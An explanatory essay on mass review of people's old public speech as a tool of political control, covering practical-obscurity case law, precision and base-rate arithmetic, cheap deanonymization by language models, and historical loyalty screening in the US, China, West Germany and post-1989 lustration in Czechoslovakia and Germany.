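# Mass automated review of old public speech as an instrument of political control

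## What is mass review of old public speech, and what used to limit it?

Mass review of old public speech is the practice of searching what whole groups of people published in the past for remarks that a government, an employer or a campaigner now holds against them. Suppose that in 2016 a nurse wrote some forty comments on a local news site, under her own name, against her country's military support for an ally. The comments were lawful, a few dozen people read them, and she has since forgotten most of them. In 2026 she applies for a job at a public hospital. Since she wrote the comments, the health ministry has adopted a rule against hiring anyone who has "undermined the alliance", and its staff now search everything each applicant has ever posted.

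Her comments are part of a speech archive, the stored record of what people have published, including posts, comments, articles, petitions and signed letters. Review of old speech means searching that record for remarks made before the search began. In loyalty screening, an authority checks the political record of everyone in a group, such as all applicants for a job or a visa, as a condition of letting them in. It is much older than the internet, and review of old speech is one way of doing it.

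Officials who monitor speech as it appears must decide beforehand whom or what to watch, and they apply the rules then in force. Reviewers of old speech can put off both decisions for ten years. The U.S. Supreme Court described the advantage of such a delay in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about stored records of a mobile phone's location. Police who wanted to reconstruct someone's movements used to depend on scarce records and poor memories. But phone companies kept location logs for up to five years on all 400 million devices in the country, so police no longer needed to pick a suspect before the recording started. The Court wrote that this capacity "runs against everyone", which is also true of a speech archive. However, the Court also relied on the fact that a phone logs its location without its owner doing anything beyond switching it on, and that reasoning does not fit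 speech that people chose to publish.

Mass review also differs from censorship, because a censor wants a remark removed, while a reviewer has every reason to leave it up as evidence. If a censor had deleted the nurse's comments in 2016, she might well have kept her job in 2026. A reviewer can read her public comments in a browser and doesn't need to intercept anything, whereas reading her private messages would take a wiretap or a cooperative messaging company.

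The searcher may be a state, an employer or a private list-maker. A list-maker is a person or group that collects names and remarks and publishes them or passes them on. States can prosecute people, refuse or cancel their visas, and bar them from public jobs. Employers can dismiss people or decline to hire them, and rejected applicants may never learn why. List-makers usually cannot impose penalties themselves, so they rely on a state or an employer to act on their lists.

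### The four steps

Before anyone can punish the nurse for her comments, somebody has to find them, tie them to her, judge them against the rule, and act on the judgement. If any one of these steps fails, she is safe. Her chance of a penalty is therefore a product of four chances, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded:

$$P(\text{penalty}) = P(\text{found}) \times P(\text{tied to her}) \times P(\text{judged a breach}) \times P(\text{acted on})$$

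If, for illustration, each of the four chances is one in ten, their product is one in ten thousand. If better tools raise the first three to nine in ten and the fourth stays the same, the product rises to about one in fourteen. The increase comes from easier searching and reading, without anyone becoming more vindictive.

*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) defines online information as obscure when it lacks at least one of four things a stranger needs to discover or understand it: visibility to search engines, access without a password or similar barrier, identification of the person concerned, and clarity.

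Whether anyone finds an online remark depends on whether it shows up in search and whether the page is open to the public. Hartzog and Stutzman cite estimates that general search engines could not reach 80 to 99 percent of the web, so at the time even a public comment on a small site could be very hard to find.

The second step is to identify the speaker. A pseudonym protects its user here, and a common name offers some protection too. Working out which real person is behind a pseudonymous account is called deanonymization. A searcher can also mistakenly attribute a stranger's words to the nurse because the two share a name.

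Clarity matters when somebody judges the remark. Hartzog and Stutzman draw on the researcher danah boyd, who described teenagers writing messages that friends read one way and outsiders another. An official who lacks the context may miss a remark that breaches the rule or mistake a joke for a sincere statement.

None of the four factors seems to affect the last step, the decision, because obscurity protects speakers only before then. Once an official has the comments, the speaker's name and an adverse judgement, only law, politics or the official's own reluctance can prevent action against the speaker.

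### Practical obscurity

Practical obscurity is the protection a public record has because finding and reading it takes too much work. The phrase gained legal standing through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a case about criminal records.

The FBI held "rap sheets", which list arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an organisation of journalists, requested the records of four members of the Medico family under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents. A state crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organised crime. The FBI released the records of three of the Medicos after their deaths but refused to release any on the fourth, Charles. *Out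 of sight, out of bounds*, an account by the Reporters Committee, which lost the case, dates the lawsuit to 1979, ten years before it ended.

The journalists argued that a man's privacy interest in a list of his arrests and convictions is close to zero, because these are public events and courthouses keep the papers. The appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, and several of its reasons apply almost word for word to old speech.

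One reason was that a compiled record can reveal more than its separate items. The justices saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. They inferred this partly from the federal funds spent on compiling the records, which the government would have had no reason to spend if the records had been freely available. Another reason was that people forget. In an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron noticeboards, the Court had recognised a cadet's privacy interest in an episode that others might since have "wholly forgotten". It now extended that interest to ordinary citizens, and observed that computers keep information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned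 80, the age at which the FBI discarded a rap sheet. The justices also considered that a journalist has no better claim under the Act than anyone else, so a file open to CBS would also be open to someone deciding whether to employ Charles Medico, rent him a house or lend him money.

The Court applied the rule to private citizens' rap sheets as a category, so judges did not have to weigh each file separately. The U.S. Department of Justice passed that rule on to federal agencies in *FOIA Update*, its guidance on the decision.

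But the decision protects the nurse less than its language suggests. It interprets the privacy exemption in a statute on document requests, and a footnote separates that question from whether the Constitution protects privacy. It also restrained only the release of files to outsiders. The FBI went on compiling and using rap sheets, so the decision did not hold back the state, which has the heaviest penalties. Congress had also already authorised the release of rap sheets to banks, licensing officials, the securities industry and nuclear licensees. The argument from expense has a further weakness that the justices had no reason to consider in 1989. If the expense of compiling a dossier is the evidence that its contents were obscure, then cheaper compiling weakens that evidence as well as the protection the expense provided.

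American judges have since applied the idea more readily to paper records than to the web. Hartzog and Stutzman describe a New Jersey case in which the state's supreme court ordered officials to black out social security numbers in land records before giving the records in bulk to a company that was building a searchable database, even though anyone could read the same records at the clerk's office. Online, judges have tended to treat a page as public if it has no password. Under that approach, the nurse's comments were fully public from the day she wrote them.

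European judges have gone further towards her position. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Romanian intelligence file that recorded, among other things, a conviction over two protest letters the applicant had written as a student in the 1940s. The court held that even public information can fall within a person's private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it, especially when it concerns the distant past. In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), a case about search engines, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned similarly that searching someone's name gives any internet user a structured overview of that person, assembled from pieces that would otherwise have been very hard to connect.

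Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger point out in *Big Data in Small Hands* (2013) that people mean most of what they disclose for a select group, and that the effort and expense of searching used to keep it roughly within that group, an effect known as practical obscurity. In an essay on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (2013), they add that competent and determined searchers can always find what they want, and that effort deters only the less committed. A security service with a particular grudge against the nurse could have found her comments in any decade, but it could hardly have done the same for every applicant to every hospital.

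Language models weaken the second kind of protection. A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can read, classify and write text on instruction. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that practical obscurity no longer holds for pseudonymous accounts. According to the paper, the models mostly use the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but they work far more cheaply and take minutes where a person might need hours. Suppliers usually price this work by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word or part of one, so the cost of reading an archive depends on its length.

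### How to score a screening program

A program that reviews an archive produces flags. A flag, which a person can also set, marks a remark or its author as meeting the criterion. A flag on someone who does not meet it is a false positive.

Two measures describe how good the flags are. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that the program flags. An experiment by Lermen and colleagues on the second step, tying words to a person, shows how the two come apart. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, stripped out the names, links and handles, and set a model with web search to work out who each one was. It named 226 people correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and made no identification for the rest. Precision was therefore 226 out of 251, or 90 percent, and recall was 226 out of 338, or 67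 percent. (People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying very hard to hide, and the researchers say that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.)

A searcher can usually trade precision for recall, or the reverse. A program that flags only near-certain cases will have high precision but miss many people, while one that flags the slightest hint will have high recall but wrongly flag many people. The choice depends on which error the searcher fears more. A ministry afraid of letting in one disloyal nurse has little reason of its own to worry about the nurses it wrongly flags.

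Precision also depends on something outside the program, the base rate: the share of the screened group that really does meet the criterion. Lermen and colleagues make the point about matching accounts, where a low prior chance that any match exists means that most guesses will be wrong. The same arithmetic applies to the judging step. Write $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall, and $f$ for the share of innocent people whom the program flags by mistake. Then

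$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In another example with invented figures, a program with a recall of 90 percent reviews 100,000 applicants and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent ones.

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who meet the criterion | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 18,000 | 900 |
| False positives | 4,000 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |

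The program is the same in both columns. In the second, more than five out of six flagged applicants have done nothing the rule forbids, because there are so many innocent people it can wrongly flag. Mass review tends to look like the second column whenever few people in the population meet the criterion, and searching everyone instead of a few suspects lowers the base rate.

All of this assumes that whether someone meets the criterion is a matter of fact. That is true of account matching, because the nurse either wrote the comment or did not. But whether the comment "undermined the alliance" is a matter of judgement, and two officials may well disagree about it. A precision figure for that step can only measure how often the program agrees with whichever official supplied the answers.

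## How did earlier loyalty campaigns find and punish past speech?

Governments screened whole groups of people for old opinions long before the work could be automated. The United States began in 1947 and West Germany in 1972. In 1957 China punished far more people than either of them, mostly without screening. In each country someone had to collect the old remarks, and how they did it largely determined who was punished.

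### The United States: loyalty files and a private list

President Harry Truman set up a commission on the loyalty of federal employees in November 1946. According to a reference article published by EBSCO, Attorney General Tom Clark and the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover helped push the commission towards a strict program. On 21 March 1947 Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which required an investigation of every federal employee and every applicant for a federal job.

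For most people, the investigation consisted of looking up a name. Teaching American History's *Executive Order 9835* lists the places to search, including the files of the FBI and of the House Un-American Activities Committee, a congressional committee that pursued alleged communists, as well as schools, former employers and the applicant's references. Agents opened a full investigation, with interviews of neighbours and colleagues, only if the search turned up something "derogatory". Nobody read through what an ordinary postal clerk had published, so a remark could hurt the clerk only if an informant, police officer or congressional investigator had already recorded it under the right name.

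Much of the material concerned people's past associations. The Attorney General published a list of organisations he considered subversive, and under the order even "sympathetic association" with one of them was evidence of disloyalty. Someone whose name appeared on the letterhead of a relief committee for Spain in the 1930s had broken no rule, since the list did not yet exist, but could lose a government job over it ten years later.

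The historian Landon Storrs estimates that the government screened more than five million federal workers between 1947 and 1956, and that about 2,700 were dismissed and 12,000 resigned. That is roughly one dismissal for every 1,900 people screened. The resignations are harder to interpret, because some of those people would have left anyway and others left to avoid a hearing.

Accused employees could have a hearing and bring a lawyer, but the FBI could withhold its informants' names. Dorothy Bailey, who worked for the federal employment service, lost her job on reports from people whom neither she nor her loyalty board could identify. The Supreme Court split evenly on her case in 1951, which left the dismissal in place.

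Even employees who had been cleared could be judged again. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower replaced Truman's order with a stricter one, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Executive Order* on the U.S. National Archives' teaching site. It required every agency to review the file of each employee who had gone through a full investigation under the 1947 order and decide the case again, even if the employee had said nothing new since. This part of the program came closest to the rereading of old speech that section 1 describes, but it covered only people on whom the FBI already had a thick file. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cole v. Young* that agencies could use the program's summary powers only for posts that affect national security, which excluded most federal jobs.

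The broadcasting industry used a private list. In June 1950 *Counterattack*, an anti-communist newsletter founded by former FBI agents, published *Red Channels*, a paperback naming 151 actors, writers, musicians and broadcasters. It listed the committees, petitions, rallies and benefit evenings that the compilers could connect with each person, some of them well over ten years old. They worked from letterheads, event programmes, back issues of the communist *Daily Worker* and congressional reports, including an index of nearly 2,000 pages that committee staff compiled in 1944, and didn't go through anyone's scripts or songs.

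The companies that paid for programmes, not the publishers, had power over performers' contracts. In August 1950 General Foods dropped the actress Jean Muir from a television comedy after a small number of protest calls about her entry. The company explained that controversial performers might put off customers. That reasoning applied whether or not the entry was accurate, so nobody involved had a motive to check it. Performers had no effective legal remedy until 1962, when a New York jury awarded the radio host John Henry Faulk 3.5 million dollars against the makers of a similar list. An appeal court later cut the sum.

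### China: criticism on request

In 1956 Mao Zedong adopted the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom" for a looser policy on debate, and in the spring of 1957 the Communist Party asked non-members to criticise its officials. *The 1957-1958 Anti-Rightist Campaign in China* (Vidal, 2016) describes intellectuals who hesitated for a long time and spoke up only when the authorities insisted.

Mao had meanwhile written to Party colleagues that he would strike back when the time was right, according to the 8964 Museum, which commemorates the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. In public he kept urging people to speak loudly and broadly. From June the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, ran more and more articles against "rightists". Historians still disagree over whether Mao set a trap from the start or changed his mind when the criticism was harsher than he expected.

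When the Party published Mao's February speech in June, the printed version contained six tests for telling useful criticism from harmful, which his listeners had not heard. In July, superiors therefore judged what people had said in May by rules that were not public when they spoke.

The officials hardly had to search for the remarks, since the critics had made them at meetings the Party itself had called, in newspapers or on wall posters. Officials learned of other remarks through denunciations. Intellectuals began to expose each other, the 8964 Museum writes, and an encyclopedia article, *Anti-Rightist Campaign*, adds that officials and intellectuals used the campaign against rivals. A colleague can report a dinner conversation that appears in no archive, but can also invent one.

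Quotas changed the procedure more than anything else. Units received a number of rightists to find, often about 5 percent of their members, and officials then looked for remarks to fit. The program described in Section 1 instead starts with a criterion and identifies however many people meet it. A former student of Chinese at Shandong University recalled that the student's year, the class of 1956, had a quota of seven. The student escaped at first but was labeled a rightist in 1958. One of the more decent Party members among the classmates explained privately that the quota had still not been filled.

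Personnel departments kept a dossier, or *dang'an*, on students and urban employees, with their family background, superiors' assessments, confessions and political verdicts. The dossier made the label last, because it followed people from school to job and from job to job. They could not read it. Between 1959 and 1964 the Party "forgave" some rightists, but Vidal notes that they remained rightists and were among the first targets when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966.

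Officially, 552,877 people received the rightist label. Vidal notes that this figure excludes relatives who suffered with them and people punished under neighbouring labels such as "centre-rightist" or "anti-socialist element". Most historians accept about one million victims as the low estimate. Others estimate as many as three million, or five million if they include a later campaign of 1962 to 1965. *The Long-Run Impact of China's Anti-Rightist Campaign*, a thesis on county records, also reports that more than a million people were demoted, dismissed or ousted. It finds that counties with harsher purges were poorer decades later, and attributes part of the damage to the loss of schoolteachers. Punishments ranged from wage cuts and dismissal to exile in the countryside, labour camps and prison.

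No court or appeals board held the campaign back, and relief came twenty years later with a change of leaders. In 1978 the Party removed the remaining labels. It then reviewed the verdicts and "corrected" some 550,000 cases, nearly all of the official total. If the Party's own review is right, almost everyone the campaign labeled was labeled wrongly.

But the Party never conceded that. Radio Free Asia's *Fifty Years On, Deaths, Persecution of Anti-Rightist Era Still Taboo in China* (2007) summarises the official position at the time, which was that the first, narrow campaign was necessary and its expansion was a mistake. The Party refused to correct a few dozen cases, including that of Chu Anping, an editor who had complained that the Party treated the whole country as its own. Vidal attributes the refusals less to what these critics had said than to the Party's need for a few real rightists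 to justify the campaign.

### West Germany: the routine inquiry

On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed on a resolution soon known as the *Radikalenerlass*, or Radicals Decree. It restated an existing rule that civil servants must stand up for the constitutional order at all times. Applicants who engaged in "anti-constitutional" activities could not enter public service. Membership in an organisation with anti-constitutional aims, even a legal one, raised doubts about an applicant that as a rule justified rejection (full wording in Schäfer and Mensing 1976, *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*).

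The historian Dominik Rigoll observes that the resolution did not define such activities or organisations, or set out a procedure for finding the people concerned. The state interior ministers filled the gap with the routine inquiry (*Regelanfrage*). A hiring office sent every applicant's name to the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, the domestic intelligence service, which searched its databases and reported any findings. Officials had previously reserved these checks for sensitive posts, such as those with access to secrets.

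The files recorded much ordinary political activity. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union argued in *1984 schon 1975?* (1976) that the questions at applicants' hearings came from the intelligence service, so the questions revealed what it had stored, by then partly in electronic data banks. According to the weekly newspaper Jungle World, officials in Baden-Württemberg questioned applicants' fitness for demonstrating against higher bus fares or running for a left-wing group in student elections. They refused one would-be teacher for signing a statement against the state's own version of the decree.

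Officials could act only on speech they could tie to a name. In 1977 a student newspaper in Göttingen printed a pseudonymous article about the murder of the federal prosecutor Siegfried Buback by left-wing terrorists. The author admitted to a secret joy at the news and then argued against killing. According to Ruebke (2018), the commissioner whom Lower Saxony appointed to examine the decree's effects, thirteen professors in the state republished the article under their own names, and the government threatened them with dismissal. It later dropped those proceedings, but it suspended one of the professors, the psychologist Peter Brückner, on reduced pay for years. The article's author remained unknown until he identified himself in 2001.

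Ruebke also published the most careful count of the routine inquiry for any one state. It can stand beside two sets of national figures.

| | Checks | Checks with findings | Applicants rejected | Rejected, as share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1973 to mid-1975 | 454,000 | 5,700 (1.3%) | 328 | 0.07% |
| Lower Saxony, 1972–1988 | 168,931 | 729 (0.4%) | 141 | 0.08% |
| West Germany, 1972–1991, highest estimate | 3.5 million | 35,000 (1.0%) | 1,250 | 0.04% |

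The 454,000 checks and 328 rejections in the first row come from the World Socialist Web Site (2018), a partisan source that attributes them to the Federal Interior Ministry. The 5,700 findings are less well attested, though the resulting share is close to the one implied by Rigoll's figure of 35,000 for the whole period. Lower Saxony's numbers come from state archives and intelligence reports. They are the only ones available year by year, though the yearly entries add up to slightly different totals.

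In Lower Saxony the intelligence service raised concerns about 0.43 percent of applicants. The state rejected 19 percent of those, which is the 0.08 percent of all applicants shown in the table. It hired the rest, or at least did not reject them on these grounds. Concerns peaked at 194 in 1975 and rejections at 37 in 1976. From 1984 to 1988 the state sent the service roughly 43,000 more names, received 44 concerns and rejected no one.

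The total number of people West Germany screened is disputed. *Parlamentarische und zivilgesellschaftliche Initiativen zur Aufarbeitung des sogenannten Radikalenerlasses* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2017), a paper by the German parliament's research service, gives about 3.5 million, as does Rigoll. In *Verfassungsfeinde im Land?*, Hilges and Schnorr (2020) trace that number to the political scientist Gerard Braunthal, who gave it as an upper limit, and also cite another author's estimate of about one million. A figure of 1.4 million also circulates. Hilges and Schnorr explain that every national total is an estimate because the states' statistics are incomplete.

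Some rough arithmetic shows why the estimates lie so far apart. Lower Saxony had about 12 percent of the West German population, and if every state had checked people at its rate, the total would come to about 1.4 million. Baden-Württemberg had about 15 percent and, by Jungle World's account, checked more than 600,000 people, which scales up to about four million. The early national pace points the same way. At 454,000 checks in two and a half years, officials would have needed until 1991 to reach 3.5 million, yet the federal government and the states under Social Democratic leadership gave up routine inquiries around 1979. The top figure therefore looks too high, and the truth probably lies somewhere in between. (Some of the gap may also come from counting inquiries instead of people, since a teacher could come up for a check as a trainee and again for a permanent post.)

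Estimates of rejections vary less. The parliament's researchers give about 11,000 proceedings, 1,250 applicants refused and 260 employees dismissed, and Rigoll puts refusals and dismissals together at between 1,000 and 2,000. Dissent's *McCarthyism and the German Civil Service*, written some five years into the program, reported 4,000 dismissals, which no later count supports. But the evidence for even the accepted numbers is weak. In the preface to a 2022 question to the government, left-wing members of parliament attributed these numbers to information the government had given the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. In an answer the Bundestag printed in 1985, the government said that it kept no official statistics for the federal service and had no comprehensive ones for the states.

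About 80 percent of the people affected were schoolteachers and another 10 percent taught at universities, according to the research service, which also lists nurses, librarians and swimming-pool attendants. Nearly everyone affected was on the left, although the decree also applied to the right. Rigoll reports that some 1,200 members of the neo-Nazi NPD worked for the state in 1967, and that the interior ministers did nothing about them. The ministers brought in the decree in 1972, when about the same number of communists worked for the state.

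Courts limited the program but did not stop it. In May 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty and allowed officials to consider membership in a legal party, but held that membership alone did not justify exclusion and that hiring offices should not systematically obtain material on applicants from other agencies. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for a dismissed teacher, Dorothea Vogt, only in 1995. Also in 1975, the Social Democrats resolved that conduct from long ago, especially from an applicant's student days, should count only in particularly grave cases. Humanistische Union's *Vorschläge zur Änderung des Beamtenrechts* went further and proposed ignoring, as a rule, anything an applicant had done before the age of 21 or more than two years earlier. Such a rule would protect people from being punished for old speech however that speech was found, because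 it applies at the last of the four steps in section 1, when an official decides whether to act.

Protest also helped curb the practice. Local committees supported rejected applicants, foreign politicians such as François Mitterrand criticised the checks, and in 1976 Brandt himself called them a mistake. The federal government adopted a presumption of loyalty, and in 1979 it specified that its offices would send inquiries only on concrete grounds and only when they meant to hire the person. States under Christian Democratic governments continued the checks for longer, and Bavaria was the last to stop, at the end of 1991.

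The small number of rejections understates the measure's effect, because its planners had not aimed to reject many people. Hans Josef Horchem, who headed Hamburg's intelligence office, wrote in an internal report of 1971 that the measure could be politically effective without a "perfectionistic compilation of all supporters of radical organizations". The signal to everyone with similar leanings who hoped for a state job mattered more. Lawyers call the result a chilling effect, meaning that people keep silent about lawful matters because they fear consequences. Nobody has measured it in this case, but Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned parliament in 1976 that general suspicion leads to timidity and fear.

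### Index cards, informers and quotas

In the American and West German programs, a clerk could look up a name in minutes. Agents or a hearing panel then spent days on the few people about whom the search had found something, around one in a hundred or fewer in West Germany. The programs could screen millions of applicants this way only because police, informers and committee staff had already read through material and collected letterheads and membership lists. They collected from places they already distrusted, so a communist student newspaper was much more likely to end up in the files than a letter to a provincial daily. Recall, as defined in section 1, was therefore probably low for anybody outside the groups that the services already watched. The figures can't show how low, because no one counted the people whom the search missed.

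The same shortage of readers limited how often officials could change what they counted as disloyalty. A government with a new definition could search its old files again, as Eisenhower's did, but the files contained only what earlier collectors had kept under an earlier definition. Officials interested in a different subject would have had to start a new collection.

China's campaign did not run into this limit because its officials never tried to read what everyone had said. The critics had just spoken in front of them, colleagues reported whatever the officials had missed, and with a quota to fill, officials could make do with weak evidence. A quota of 5 percent is about seventy times the West German rejection rate of 1973 to 1975. Mass punishment of past speech therefore doesn't require mass reading, but it does seem to require courts that don't interfere and either mass reading or a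 population that officials can frighten into informing. Neither the United States nor West Germany met both conditions.

The work of reading files is also one reason the West German totals remain uncertain. In January 2022 members of the German parliament asked how many people the state had checked, refused and dismissed since 1972. The government replied in *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass* that its offices had already destroyed some of the files under data protection and archive rules. Staff would have to go through the rest one by one, largely by hand, which the government considered too much to ask of them.

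## How did lustration judge people's pasts after a change of regime?

A government that replaces a dictatorship inherits its officials and secret files, and has to decide which officials to keep. Lustration is the practice of checking these officials, and applicants for their posts, for the part they played in the old regime. The Czech sociologist Jiřina Šiklová, in *Lustration or the Czech Way of Screening*, traces the word to the Latin *lustratio*, a purification by sacrifice. She defines lustration as screening people in positions of influence for past ties to the state security service.

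Lustration usually judges people by what they did and rarely by what they thought. Czechoslovakia's 1991 law barred people from posts such as head of a ministry department if they had held an office listed in the law or if the secret police had registered them as collaborators. It could therefore exclude an engineer who had agreed to inform on colleagues, but not a columnist who had only praised the Communist Party in print, even every week for twenty years.

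Supporters of lustration call it a safeguard for a young democracy and reject the word "purge". Czechoslovakia's Constitutional Court set out their case in a judgment of November 1992, which appears in English in the Czech Constitutional Court's *Overview of the most important legal regulations* (1992). Until the end of 1989 the Party had filled every important post by its own political criteria, and the judges saw no reason why a democratic state should keep the officials the Party had chosen. They reasoned that the law did not punish anyone for the past and only set conditions, until the end of 1996, for holding certain posts. They also saw a danger in a secret police directive, issued eleven days after the revolution began, that had ordered officers to spread their network of agents into positions of real influence.

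Someone who lost a job under the law may not have seen much difference between a condition of employment and a punishment. The political scientist Kieran Williams also objected, in *A Scorecard for Czech Lustration* (1999), that nobody produced an assessment of the threat when parliament passed the law in 1991 or renewed it in 1995, so it is impossible to establish whether lustration protected anything.

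### Denazification and its backlog

The Allies had tried something much broader in Germany after 1945. In the American zone, people who wanted to keep or obtain a responsible job had to complete a 131-question form called the *Fragebogen*. Most of the questions were about offices and memberships, but some were about opinion. Respondents had to name the party they had voted for in November 1932 and list all their publications and public speeches since 1923. Officers checked the answers against the Nazi Party's membership cards, which American troops had captured. In March 1946 the Americans handed the judging to German tribunals, and every adult in the zone had to submit a shorter form.

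In the American zone of occupied Germany, about 13 million people filled in a questionnaire about their Nazi-era pasts, and roughly 3.5 million of them had a record that required a tribunal's decision. The tribunals could not keep up, and amnesties for the young and the poor disposed of more than two million cases without a hearing. The tribunals decided just under a million cases. They classed fewer than 2,000 people as "major offenders", the top category, and about half of all those judged as "followers", who typically paid a fine. Many tribunals had begun with minor Nazi Party members, whose employers wanted them back, and left the serious cases until later. By 1948 the Americans wanted to finish, and many of the worst offenders got off lightly.

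The forms were quick to collect and check against the card index, but judging the cases caused a backlog because the criterion covered more than a quarter of all adults. The governments that dealt with communist officials after 1989 chose narrower criteria.

### Czechoslovakia: two lists and a certificate

The Czechoslovak act, *Zákon č. 451/1991 Sb* (Federální shromáždění, 1991), consists mainly of two lists of positions, which *Lustration and Lapse of Time* (Kosař, 2008) calls "protected" and "suspect". The protected positions include judgeships and senior posts in ministries, the army, the police, state broadcasting, universities, the central bank and state-owned companies. Members of parliament are not covered, because voters may choose whom they like.

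The law treats certain positions held between February 1948 and November 1989 as suspect. It covers officers of the secret police (the StB), people the StB had registered as agents or informers, Party secretaries from district level upwards and members of the Party's armed militia, but not ordinary Party members. It also covers people who sat on the commissions that purged workplaces after the communist takeover of 1948 and the Soviet-led invasion of 1968, so it disqualified some people for having carried out earlier loyalty screening.

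The candidate or the appointing body asks the interior ministry for a certificate. The ministry has 60 days to check the name against the StB's records and reply. It does not check whether candidates held Party office or served in the militia, so they sign a declaration about this themselves. If the certificate is positive, the employer must give the person notice within 15 days of learning of it or move them to a post the law does not cover. The employee then has two months to challenge the dismissal in court. Nobody may publish a certificate without the person's written consent.

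Until a case reaches court, no one weighs what the person did. Kosař notes that the law has no grounds for exoneration, and that the constitutional judges struck out its few original exceptions because those exceptions treated people unequally. The law therefore treats someone who informed for a few months in 1955 the same as someone who informed for thirty years.

By September 1992 the ministry had issued 168,928 certificates, of which 15,424, or 9 percent, were positive. Czech interior ministry figures obtained by Williams for 1991 to 1997 show 303,504 screenings, of which 15,166, or 5 percent, were positive. The later positive count is lower probably because it leaves out Slovakia, which stopped applying the law after the country split in 1993. Few people lost their jobs outright. A 1995 investigation cited by Williams found no more than 100 dismissals from leading posts, or about one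 for every 150 positive certificates. Most of the others took a lower post that the law did not cover. As with the American loyalty program, nobody counted the people who left, or never applied, to avoid the check.

### How the files misled

The original law also disqualified people whom the StB had registered as "candidates" for secret cooperation or as "confidants", if they had knowingly cooperated. A candidate was somebody an StB officer hoped to recruit. Officers opened these entries without telling the person, and witnesses told the constitutional judges that some officers opened them only to look busy. According to Williams, one third of the 1,251 candidate cases that the StB closed in 1989 had ended in an agreement to inform. A candidate entry therefore had a precision (see section 1) of about 33 percent as evidence of collaboration.

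People in these categories could appeal to a commission, but accounts of its results differ widely. The judges heard that it had decided about 300 appeals and confirmed knowing collaboration in 13. Williams cites a European Commission document in which half of 580 findings were overturned. Both figures are alarming, but neither applies to everyone on the register, because innocent people had the most reason to appeal. The commission also had little evidence, because in December 1989 a deputy interior minister had ordered the StB to discard compromising material, and nearly 90 percent of the files in the department that dealt with internal enemies disappeared. In November 1992 the judges struck down both categories and abolished the commission.

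Czechoslovakia's Constitutional Court kept the categories of agent and informer, reasoning that the StB had supervised its agents closely and normally obtained their signed consent. It added that the destruction of files made it impossible to prove each person's collaboration separately. That was a strange argument to apply to people who denied their entries, since the missing files might have cleared them. The Prague court that heard individual challenges required more than a name in a reconstructed register and refused to accept microfilm copies of lost originals. The interior ministry lost at least 80 percent of its cases there, but it lost for lack of admissible evidence, so many of those people may have collaborated.

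Jan Kavan's case shows how long it could take to correct an entry. Kavan, a student activist in 1968, went into exile in London and smuggled banned books into Czechoslovakia for two decades. He returned during the revolution of 1989 and won a seat in the federal parliament in 1990. In March 1991, before the lustration law existed, a parliamentary commission named Kavan and nine other deputies on live television as registered collaborators. His file concerned meetings around 1970 with an StB officer posing as a diplomat at the Czechoslovak embassy in London. Kavan replied that he had dealt with the man over student affairs and had not known he worked for the StB. He refused to resign, went to court, and was cleared of knowing collaboration in 1996, two years before he became foreign minister.

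The commission identified the right man, and the meetings had taken place, but it was wrong to accept the interpretation of them by the secret police (StB). Williams writes that all ten deputies protested their innocence, and that in most cases it was unclear whether they had knowingly worked with the StB. He credits the law, with its confidential certificates, with largely ending such public accusations. According to Kosař, though, both camps in the 2008 presidential contest still used incomplete StB files to discredit the other side's candidate.

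### Germany: the archive reports and the employer decides

The German parliament passed the Stasi Records Act on 14 November 1991, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Legal Basis*. The act put the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, in the care of a federal commissioner. Joachim Gauck, the first commissioner, wanted among other things to prevent former Stasi staff from using what they knew about people to dominate them.

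The German procedure separates the search from the decision. According to the Bundesarchiv's *Access for Public and Private Agencies*, only bodies with a legal basis may request a search, and only on people in groups that the act names. The archive checks that the request is lawful, then searches for signs that the person worked for the Stasi, officially or as an informer. It reports what the file contains without judging it. If the file shows only that the Stasi spied on the person, the archive generally leaves this out of its report. The requesting body decides what follows, and it may use the report only for the purpose stated in its request.

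According to the Stasi records commissioner's report for the mid-1990s, which the Deutscher Bundestag printed in 1997, staff still searched the most important of the Stasi's 1,381 card indexes about people by hand. If a card led to a file, somebody had to request it from the stacks and read it. By then the office had received over two million screening requests and had reported more or less serious findings in about 120,000 cases, or 6 percent. In some parts of the public service, only 1 to 3 percent of staff had to leave. The commissioner knew of no representative survey, so the overall share who had to leave is uncertain. But even 1 percent is more than ten times the rate at which West Germany had rejected applicants under the Radicals Decree.

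German employers and courts could judge each person individually, which Czech employers could not. Labour judges considered how long and how intensively someone had worked for the Stasi, why they had started and stopped, and how they had behaved in the public service since 1990. Minor informers with several years of loyal service often kept their jobs. But decisions were inconsistent, because many agencies developed guidelines late, administrative courts were stricter than labour courts, and judges often assessed the same facts very differently.

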